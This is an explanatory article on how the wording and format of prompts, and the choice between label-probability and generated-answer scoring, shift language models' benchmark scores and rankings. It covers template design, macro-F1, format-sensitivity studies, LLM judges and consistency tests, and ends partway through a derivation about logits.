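# How the wording of prompts draws out a language model's knowledge, and what scores on simple tasks leave out

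## Prompt templates and how a model's answers are scored

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers test these models with questions in ordinary language, and the scores depend both on what the model has learned and on how they ask. How they ask can change the score greatly. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) had a Google model with 137 billion parameters classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With no worked examples before the question, it got 51.0% right, about the same as random guessing. With five labelled reviews before the question, it got 92.3% right without any retraining. Someone who saw only the first score would have wrongly concluded that the model could not tell positive reviews from negative ones.

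A prompt is the text a model receives. To test a model on thousands of items, researchers create the prompts from a prompt template, which is fixed text with slots for the details of each item.

### The parts of a template

*PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for writing and sharing templates, and treats a template as a function. The function takes a record from a dataset, such as a review with a label stored as 0 or 1, and returns two pieces of text, the prompt and the expected answer. On this view, writing a template is closer to programming than to labelling data, because one careless line affects every item in the test.

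The input, the item itself, is the only part every template needs. The writer may add an instruction that states the task, a list of the permitted labels, a required output format, worked examples, and an answer cue, which is a final word or phrase after which the model should answer. Templates for chat models also include chat tags, which separate the standing instructions, the user's message and the model's reply.

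Take an invented review whose correct label is "positive". One way to present it comes from the collection that Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used to train a model called T0. It adds nothing to the review except an answer cue:

```
The plot wanders, but the two leads are so good that I never
once checked my watch. The sentiment expressed for the movie is
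```

A fuller template, also invented, might produce this:

```
Decide whether the film review below is negative or positive
about the film as a whole.
Permitted labels: negative, positive
Reply with one label and nothing else.
```

Review: The plot wanders, but the two leads are so good that I
never once checked my watch.
Sentiment:
```

Here the opening sentence is the instruction, the next two lines give the labels and the output format, and "Sentiment:" is the cue. The short version is underspecified because it does not state the task or the permitted answers. A reader who saw it without context might finish the sentence with "mixed" or "one of grudging affection". Worked examples would go above the review, each with its own label.

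In *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used much the same parts to build prompts for classifying social media posts. They noticed that an output-format constraint, such as "only reply" with one of two labels, kept the models from declining to answer on the grounds that they were AI.

Whoever writes a template also chooses the words that stand for each label. Sanh and colleagues' collection has eleven templates for one set of film reviews, and the same stored label becomes "positive", "good", "Yes" or "They loved it" depending on the template. One template ends with "This is definitely not a", so the correct continuation for a glowing review is "negative review".

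### Base models, instruction-tuned models and worked examples

A base model has been trained only to continue text, so when given a film review, it is likely to produce more film review. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) found that models given bare prompts often described the film further instead of producing a label. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions and paired with good responses. This is a form of fine-tuning, the general name for further training on labelled examples. It makes the model much more likely to give a label when asked for one.

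Worked examples can partly serve the same purpose without any training. The usual terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has several. For GPT-3, "several" typically meant 10 to 100, as many as would fit. None of these prompts changes the model's weights. Brown and colleagues conceded that zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form of answer to give. Their example was a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres, which doesn't specify what the table should contain.

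A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Later versions of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describe two forms. In the few-shot form, each example shows a question, the intermediate steps and then the answer. In the zero-shot form, the prompt only adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

### Two ways to score an answer

There are two common ways to decide what a model answered, and they can give different results for the same review.

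Label-probability scoring gets an answer without having the model write anything. The tester gives the model the prompt, reads the probability of every possible next token, and takes the more probable of the permitted labels as the answer. The numbers below are invented to show how this might work for the review above.

| Next token | Short prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.004 | 0.81 |
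| negative | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| all other tokens together | 0.990 | 0.07 |

Under the full prompt, the method correctly returns "positive". Under the short prompt, it returns "negative" because 0.006 is more than 0.004, although the model put 99% of its probability on words that are not labels. Pecher and colleagues object that the method ignores how large the probabilities are, so a decision between two tiny ones may be effectively random.

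Another flaw, according to Wei and colleagues, is that a model may spread probability over many ways of saying yes, which leaves less for the word "yes" itself. To fix this, they added the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers to the end of the prompt, so that the model was given the exact wording.

When a label is longer than one token, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer labels tend to score lower. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "They loved it" a joint probability of 0.18 and the six tokens of "They didn't like it!" a joint probability of 0.04. The first label has the higher joint probability, but the second scores higher per token, at 0.58 (the sixth root of 0.04) against 0.56 (the cube root of 0.18). Brown and colleagues compared answers per token on most tasks. On three datasets they instead divided each answer's probability by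 its probability after a bare cue such as "Answer:", which corrects for phrases that are common whatever the question. Sanh and colleagues made no correction for length. Scores from different papers can therefore differ solely because of how they were calculated.

Generated-answer scoring lets the model write and then applies a rule to the text. Pecher and colleagues allowed up to 50 tokens, always taking the most probable next one, and searched the result for the permitted labels. If exactly one label appeared, that was the answer. Otherwise, the item got no label. Under the full prompt, a model might write "Positive", which the rule accepts. Under the short prompt, it might write "one of warmth towards the cast", which contains no label and so gets no credit. A wordier model might write "Mostly positive, with one negative remark about the plot". A human reader would call that correct, but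 the rule rejects it because it contains two labels.

Scoring a model by its label probabilities sometimes gives a very different result from scoring the answers it generates. Pecher and colleagues tested the base version of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B on film reviews with ten bare templates. Its average accuracy was 69.2% when scored by label probabilities and 4.1% when scored by generated answers.

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that testers often could not interpret their free text, so ranking the options by label probability was the practical alternative. This reason is weaker for instruction-tuned models. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the written answer on multiple-choice questions and found that the first token "heavily misrepresents" what such models write, especially on sensitive topics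 where they may refuse. It also found the first-token method more sensitive to prompt format. The experiment covered only the first token of a reply, so it doesn't show how well the probability of a whole answer would work. The written answer is the better default for a chat model because it is what a user would see, but label probabilities may reveal abilities that a base model's written answers don't show.

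### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In one dataset that Mu and colleagues used, 781 posts are bragging and 5,915 are not, so a program that always answered "not bragging" would be 88% accurate.

Macro-F1 guards against this. For each label, count the true positives (TP, items that have the label and get it), the false positives (FP, items that get it wrongly) and the false negatives (FN, items that have it and do not get it). Then

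$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, however rare each one is.

If 12 of 100 posts contain bragging, a program that always answers "not bragging" has an accuracy of 88%. Its F1 is 0 for bragging and 176/188, or 0.94, for the other label, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.47. A second program finds 9 of the 12 bragging posts and wrongly flags 11 ordinary ones. Its accuracy is 86%, its F1 scores are 18/32 and 154/168, or 0.56 and 0.92, and its macro-F1 is 0.74. Most people who wanted to find bragging would choose the second program, which has the higher macro-F1 but the lower accuracy.

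### From fill-in-the-blank probes to template collections

Researchers were writing prompt templates before chat models existed. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested how many facts a model learns just from being trained to predict words. They mainly studied BERT, a Google model trained to fill in masked words. They wrote one template for each kind of fact, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for places of birth, then replaced [S] with a name and had the model rank about 21,000 words for [O]. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. On Wikidata facts covering 41 relations, the larger BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time and in the top ten about 60% of the time.

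Petroni and colleagues found that, for some relations, other wordings could score higher or lower than the template they had chosen. They concluded that their scores were a lower bound on the models' knowledge. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later work by others in which a more varied set of prompts raised BERT's scores significantly.

GPT-3 shifted researchers' attention from filling single blanks to performing whole tasks, and from the wording of prompts to the examples in them. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that GPT-3 had to answer from memory, Brown and colleagues measured 14.6% accuracy with no examples, 23.0% with one and 29.9% with many. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they would rarely have contained the fact needed, but they could show the kind of answer wanted. This effect is easier to see on LAMBADA, a test in which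 the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing tells a model that merely continues text to stop after one word, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues recast the items as sentences with a blank and put solved ones in front, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. A single solved example lowered it from 76.2% to 72.5%, perhaps because one is too few to establish a pattern.

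In 2021 two groups used templates to train models. Wei and colleagues took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each by hand. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. During training, each item was put into a randomly chosen template. They said they wrote ten to keep the model from fitting itself to any one phrasing. They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN, and tested it on types of task they had left out of its training. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN scored 92.6% on the film-review sentences, averaged over templates. Before tuning, the same model had scored 51.0% with no examples and 92.3% with five. Tuning and examples raised the score to almost the same level, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability.

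Sanh and colleagues gathered templates by open call. Thirty-six contributors at 24 institutions used Bach and colleagues' tool to write 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 each. The guidelines asked for at least five to ten templates per dataset, in language that a non-specialist adult could follow, and encouraged contributors to vary the style. One template for spotting duplicate questions has the speaker pose as a website administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. The researchers sought variety because they wanted a model that could handle any phrasing, and because nobody yet knew what made a prompt effective. Sanh and colleagues found that extra templates clearly helped, whereas Wei and colleagues saw almost no effect. Bach and colleagues report that in early trials, templates that left out the permitted answers tended to do worse.

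With several templates per dataset, researchers also had to decide which score to publish. Wei and colleagues reported both the average over templates and the result for the template that did best on a development set. Sanh and colleagues reported the median and interquartile range. They did not select a best template because, they argued, choosing a prompt with labelled data means the test is no longer truly zero-shot.

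### Three reasons for a wrong answer

When a model gets an item wrong, it may lack the knowledge, it may misread the request, or the tester may have scored its answer wrongly. The sample outputs that Petroni and colleagues print for BERT include likely cases of the first and third. BERT seems to have lacked the knowledge when, asked what language Carl III used, it offered German, Latin, French, English and Spanish, in that order, but not Swedish. The scoring was at fault in two other cases. BERT's first choice to complete "Birds have" was "wings", but the answer key had "feathers", and it said that an English bulldog is a subclass of "dogs", but the key had "dog". The clearest case of misreading comes from LAMBADA, where a model could often find the right word once the format made clear that the answer should be one word.

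Reading the model's raw output shows whether the scoring was at fault, but label-probability scoring produces no output to read. Rewording the prompt, listing the labels or adding examples shows whether the model misread the request. If the answer is still wrong after these checks, the remaining explanation is that the model lacks the knowledge. That diagnosis is always provisional, because someone may yet find a prompt that works.

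Correct answers also need careful interpretation. With two permitted labels, a guess is right half the time, so only a gain over chance across many items is informative. Worked examples may teach a model something new as well as clarify the request, and Brown and colleagues left open how much of each was happening in GPT-3. A model may also give a correct fact without understanding it. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might name the right birthplace only because the person and the city often occur together in its training text.

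## How far scores move when the same task is worded or formatted differently

Changing a prompt can raise a model's score, and even a slight change can lower it. Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a model's score or answers across prompts meant to ask for the same thing. From 2023 onwards, several groups measured it by changing anything from one punctuation mark to the whole instruction, and most found large effects. In 2025, another group argued that the scoring methods had caused much of the variation.

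### Separators, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of each prompt, not its meaning. Every prompt kept the task's instruction and the same worked examples in the same order, so a missing instruction or a different choice of examples cannot explain the gaps in scores they found.

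They wrote a small grammar to define which layouts count as equivalent. Its basic unit is a field, made of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the capitals in the descriptor, swap the separator, join the fields with different spacing, and renumber a list of options from (A) to [A] or to Roman numerals. Under these rules the following two formats are equivalent:

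```
Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>

PASSAGE - <text>
ANSWER - <text>
```

For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten equivalent formats at random and measured the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i)$$

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B the spread reached 76 points. The effect persisted in larger models, with extra examples and after instruction tuning. On a task that asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four labels gets about 25%, so with the colons in place something was steering the model towards wrong labels.

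Ten formats are a small sample, but testing hundreds of them on every item takes a lot of computation. Sclar and colleagues therefore built FormatSpread, a search program that uses Thompson sampling. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its unknown accuracy, which narrows as results come in. It draws one random value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, updates that format's distribution and repeats. A format with 5 correct answers out of 20 will rarely produce the highest draw, so the program seldom tests it again. The program uses half its evaluations to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst, choosing the lowest draw instead. With 51,200 evaluations across 320 formats, its estimate came within 1 point of the true spread between the best and worst formats, compared with 4 points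 when the evaluations were divided equally among the formats.

Over 320 formats, the spread between the best and worst scores had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6 for LLaMA-2-70B. Testing more formats can widen the spread but never narrow it, so it reflects the extremes a user might meet and is a poor guide to the effect of a typical change of layout.

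Sclar and colleagues also found no rule for writing good formats. They made two small edits to a format, one after the other, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the scores before, between and after the edits came in random order. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so the choice of format can affect comparisons between models. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time.

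The size of the effect also depended on the scoring method. When Sclar and colleagues checked whether the generated text began with the right answer, 24% of single small edits moved accuracy by 5 points or more. When they scored the same models and edits by label probability instead, 11% did.

### Paraphrases and model rankings

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, also changed the words of the instruction. Their experiments covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. For most of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the benchmark's instruction, either directly or by describing the task and then writing instructions from the description. One of the researchers read all of the roughly 5,000 paraphrases and threw out the faulty ones, about 10% for one benchmark and 16% for another. That left well over a hundred valid paraphrases per task.

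Model rankings changed a great deal between paraphrases of the same task. On one reasoning task, T0pp, a version of Sanh and colleagues' T0, came first of eleven models under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Very small edits could help one model and hurt another in the same family. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

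Mizrahi and colleagues measured how consistently the templates ranked the models using Kendall's W, which is 1 when every template puts the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders have nothing in common. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language puzzles, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. Each template's score came from only 100 items, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and models of similar ability would sometimes trade places by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the differences between templates were statistically significant on 21 of these 25 tasks.

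Mizrahi and colleagues recommended testing models with many paraphrases of each prompt and choosing a summary score that suits the purpose. A company building one product can search for the best prompt for each model and compare those scores. A model developer who cannot control what users type should care more about the average score across paraphrases. The choice matters because, on the language puzzles, the LLaMA-based models matched the T5-based ones when each had its best prompt but fell behind on average.

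### One character, one sentence and one embedding

Later work found similar effects in newer models. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. Scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Google's Gemma-2-9B (all instruction-tuned). Su and colleagues could move any model in their ranking to first place by changing the character.

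OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme case and most choices would change the score by less than this 46-point gap. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive. On a test of common sense, the gap was 40 points for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 29 points for the 8B version. Stating in the prompt which character separated the examples did help, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. This suggests that the model had trouble partly because it could not tell where one example ended and the next began.

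In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) wrote the same request as a statement, a question, an exclamation and a command, and gave all four versions to ten models. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, accuracy for Qwen2.5-72B differed by up to 16.7 points between styles, or five of that year's 30 problems. In that run, the models sampled their words at random. When Qwen2.5-72B always took the most probable next word, its gap shrank to 6.7 points, or two problems, which is too few to conclude much about sentence style.

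Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that a program can find texts with similar meanings by comparing the lists. Many also accept a short instruction about the task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six such models on eleven datasets. For each dataset, they had three language models write 15 instructions each, then removed near-duplicates, leaving between 38 and 45.

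For a typical dataset, the standard deviation of scores across instructions was 2% to 6% of the average score, but for one family of models it reached 30% to 45% on some datasets. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one model its best instructions and the other five their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last. In a more realistic test, a model in fifth place rose to third when it used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults. These were small embedding models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters. Rigid answer matching is unlikely to explain the results, since embedding models don't write answers that a scoring rule could misread.

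### The case against the scoring

For models that do write answers, the scoring method is a likely cause of these shifts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025, *Flaw or Artifact?*) pointed out that instruction-tuned models have seen many differently worded tasks in training, so it would be odd if a new wording hurt their performance so much. They suspected that the models were often giving the right answer in a form that the scoring failed to recognise.

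They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each benchmark, and scored the same tasks in two ways wherever they could. The first, rigid method used label-probability scoring on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, it counted the words an answer shared with the reference, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit where the reference had "50 years". The second method used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, as an LLM judge. It received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

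Hua and colleagues used two measures of sensitivity. One is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across templates. The other, the mean Spearman rank correlation, concerns the order of the models. For K models and two templates, it takes the difference d between each model's two ranks and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The final figure is the average over every pair of templates. The invented accuracies below, with ranks in brackets, show how both measures work.

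| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 (1) | 0.78 (2) | 0.74 (2) |
| B | 0.79 (2) | 0.80 (1) | 0.70 (3) |
| C | 0.71 (3) | 0.72 (3) | 0.76 (1) |
| D | 0.60 (4) | 0.65 (4) | 0.61 (4) |

Model A's accuracy averages 0.78 across the templates, with a sample standard deviation of 0.04. Models A and B swap ranks between templates 1 and 2, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. For templates 1 and 3, ρ is 0.4, and for templates 2 and 3 it is 0.2. The mean of the three correlations is 0.47. Model C rises from third to first although its accuracy changes by only 5 points, because the models' accuracies are close together.

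With m templates and no ties, the mean correlation equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where W is Kendall's W. The two numbers are almost the same when m is in the hundreds, as in Mizrahi and colleagues' work, so the W of 0.27 to 0.54 that Mizrahi and colleagues report on the language puzzles can be compared with Hua and colleagues' correlations.

The clearest change came on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25%, about what guessing among four options would give, to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The wording of the templates may explain the difference. One required replies in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A reply in that form starts with "I", so label-probability scoring probably compared tiny probabilities for the option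 letters.

The rankings also became more stable, though the amount varied by benchmark. Each row below uses the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Models | Mean correlation, rigid scoring | Mean correlation, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | one open, three proprietary | 0.59 | 0.87 |
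| MATH | all seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | all seven | not available | 0.81 |

On ARC-Challenge, almost all the disagreement disappeared. What remained may come largely from two models that were nearly tied. With the judge scoring, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 82.6% and Ministral-8B 83.5%, each with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so they would often swap ranks. Among four models, one swap between neighbors lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8.

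On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the correlation rose only to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a judge-based correlation of 0.90, but it includes the three proprietary models. Adding models of a different ability level can raise a rank correlation even if the original four remain just as hard to rank.

Rule-based scoring can be good enough, as it is on MATH. The benchmark's scoring program simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether two of them are equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Older models' scores also became more stable under the judge. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. This is evidence against the idea that prompt sensitivity was a real defect that newer models had outgrown.

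It is unclear how much of the earlier evidence this overturns. Sclar and colleagues used label probabilities or the opening words of the answer, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on much of their material, so the same problem could have affected both. But Hua and colleagues did not rerun those tasks with a judge, and they did not test the separators that Su and colleagues varied. Rigid scoring also has a parallel in practical use, where a program that expects a single letter from a model will break if the model writes a sentence, even if a person would find the right answer in it.

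### Stable averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues compared the LLM judge's verdicts with human ones. They sampled 50 questions from each benchmark and collected one model's answers under all twelve templates, for 600 answers per benchmark. Three students marked every answer against the reference. Cohen's kappa between the students' majority verdict and the judge was 0.92 over all six sets. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students also agreed least with each other there.

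The students' marks also show that for 88% of questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the answers were either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA, 68% on MATH (where the worked examples changed along with the template), 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA.

Hua and colleagues took these figures as further evidence that templates have little effect, but that is hard to accept for GPQA, where Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on 24 of the 50 questions. Random sampling did not cause this, because the models always took the most probable next word. Average accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. For example, if a model gets 50 of 100 questions right under each of two templates, but only 35 of them are the same questions, then 30 of its answers have changed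 between right and wrong.

The figures can also overstate how useful a model is, since a question counts as stable even if the model gets it wrong all twelve times. So the argument that scoring creates false variation holds up well for average accuracy, especially on easier questions, but much less well for the individual answer a person gets when asking a single question.

### Judges are sensitive to their prompts too

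An LLM judge is also a model with a prompt, so it may bring back some of the variation it was supposed to remove. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this on 25 judges and 880 items, changing only the judge's instruction. One version was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and another was "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

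A judge may also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore gave each judge an identical prompt again and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. They subtracted this rate from the rate of agreement between the two wordings. When Meta's Llama 3 8B scored the coherence of summaries, for example, its two ratings always matched under the same wording but matched for only 66.8% of summaries when the wording changed, a drop of 33.2 points. The drop for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was 6.2 points.

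Among the judges steady enough to measure, a new wording lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, which they rated from one to five. Agreement fell by 5.7 points on the truth of a statement, 4.5 on which of two responses people preferred, and 3.4 on which of two passages was more relevant. Many of the judges came from the same few companies and may behave alike. After allowing for this, the researchers could confirm a loss large enough to matter in practice, which they set at 2 points, only for coherence and truth. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, where a slight shift is enough to change the rating. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points.

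Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to judge which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, although only the order of the answers in the prompt varied. On ten of the questions he also tried a second template with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (two judges on ten questions). Some of these changes may be chance, because Yagubyan had chosen answers of nearly equal quality; the judges' own average scores for them were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge should be more consistent when one answer is plainly worse.

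Neither study directly refutes Hua and colleagues. Their judge had a reference answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it, which is easier than rating coherence or choosing between two good essays. They also tried a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge and got almost the same results, but they did not report rewording the judge's instruction. An LLM judge with a reference answer is probably better than crude matching for tasks that have a definite answer. Anyone reporting a judge's scores on tasks without a definite answer should try several wordings of its prompt.

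Open-ended tasks pose another difficulty because a new wording may change what the model tries to write. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how far the alien creatures that models describe depart from familiar forms. Its three LLM judges agreed closely with each other, but after trying five rewordings of the prompt given to the models, the researchers advised against comparing scores or rankings obtained with different wordings. Using one exact wording makes results comparable, but it brings back the risk, described by Mizrahi and colleagues, that the wording happens to suit some models better than others.

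### Frontier models on easy questions

Most of the models in these studies are well behind the best of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four, each made up of an original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

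On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. Kelly and colleagues then gave a model credit for a family only if it was consistently right across repeated tries and variations. On this measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Independent errors alone would produce part of that fall. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that new wording confused the models. Many of the variations also changed the content of the question, and 73% of all wrong answers were on visual perception, where misreading the picture is a likelier cause than misreading the request. The exam is also harder than a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original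 question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

Even so, the five best models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They could solve these problems, but not every time. The gap between the two measures was 7.6 points for the most reliable of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least reliable. More time to reason closed much more of the gap on text and symbols than on pictures.

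## Bare prompts and full instructions on simple classification tasks

Many studies of prompt sensitivity used prompts that didn't tell the model what to do. Pecher and colleagues suspected that these underspecified prompts, often based on those in the GPT-3 paper, had caused much of the variation that researchers attributed to the models. For each of three tasks, they compared ten bare templates with ten that included full instructions. In SST2, the model labels a sentence from a film review as negative or positive. In AG News, it assigns a news item to one of four topics. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B.

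One of the bare SST2 templates gives the sentence and then only this cue:

```
All in all, the film was
```

One of the full templates opens with an instruction that names the task and the labels:

```
Decide whether the sentiment of the sentence is: negative or positive. Choose only one.
```

The film sentence follows, and the prompt ends with the cue "Sentiment:". On MMLU, both kinds of template include the question and its four options, and the full templates add an instruction to reply with a single letter.

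### What the instructions changed

These are the average accuracies, in percent, of the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B over the ten templates of each kind.

| Task | Label probability, bare | Label probability, full | Generated answer, bare | Generated answer, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 4.1 | 72.7 |
| MMLU | 43.6 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 38.4 |
| AG News | 70.4 | 62.9 | 3.5 | 50.8 |

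Full instructions affected the scores of generated answers most, partly because the rigid matching rule gave no credit to a reply without a label. They also made most label-probability scores vary less across templates, with the standard deviation falling from 7.3 to 4.3 points on SST2 and from 14.4 to 0.6 on MMLU. For generated answers on SST2, it rose from 3.6 to 21.3 because the bare prompts had all failed about equally, while some of the full ones worked far better than others.

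Instruction tuning removed most of that remaining variation. The tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote the right label for 91.3% of SST2 sentences under full instructions, with a deviation of only 1.3 points. Tuning helped little without the instructions, since the same model got 14.2% under the bare prompts.

The answer cue may explain the steadier MMLU scores as much as the instruction does. Pecher and colleagues split the bare prompts by whether they gave the labels more or less probability than average. The prompts that gave more averaged 52.7%, and those that gave less averaged 22.4%, slightly worse than guessing. The overall average was 43.6%, so seven prompts must have been in the first group and three in the second. Three of the ten bare MMLU templates stop after the question, with no cue, whereas every full template ends with "Answer:". If those are the three that scored poorly, adding that one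 word to them might have removed most of the deviation.

The full templates are also more similar in wording. The bare SST2 templates range from "my emotional reaction is" to "In summary, the film was", which lead to rather different continuations, while the full templates mostly rephrase one request. This similarity alone would probably explain some of the drop in deviation.

### Where full instructions did worse

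On AG News, all three base models had lower label-probability scores with full instructions than with bare prompts. LLaMA-3.2-3B averaged 42.9% with full instructions and 53.5% with even the weaker group of bare prompts. The instruction-tuned LLaMA-2, however, did better with full instructions. On SST2, LLaMA-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 82.6% with bare prompts to 77.6% with full instructions, and the deviation rose from 5.1 to 11.9 points.

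Pecher and colleagues attribute these failures to the dataset and to models that were poorly suited to the prompts. A bias against one label could also contribute to them. Under full instructions, LLaMA-3.2-3B gave "world" an average probability of 0.089 and the science and technology label 0.011, although the four topics are equally common in AG News.

### When every label is improbable

Under bare prompts, the labels often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001. When probabilities are this low, a slight rewording can affect the answer, as the invented numbers below illustrate for one favorable review.

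| Prompt | positive | negative | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.00031 | 0.00029 | positive |
| Bare, with "movie" for "film" | 0.00029 | 0.00031 | negative |
| Full | 0.81 | 0.12 | positive |
| Full, slightly reworded | 0.78 | 0.15 | positive |

Under the bare prompt, a shift in probability of two in 100,000 reverses the answer. The model assigns both words a low probability, so which one is more probable may depend on how common each is or how naturally it follows "the film was".

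Still, Pecher and colleagues' objection that such decisions are close to random goes too far as a general rule. A model first gives every token a raw score $z$, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. When it compares two labels, all the other tokens cancel out:

$$\frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{negative})} = e^{\,z_{\text{positive}} - z_{\text{negative}}}$$

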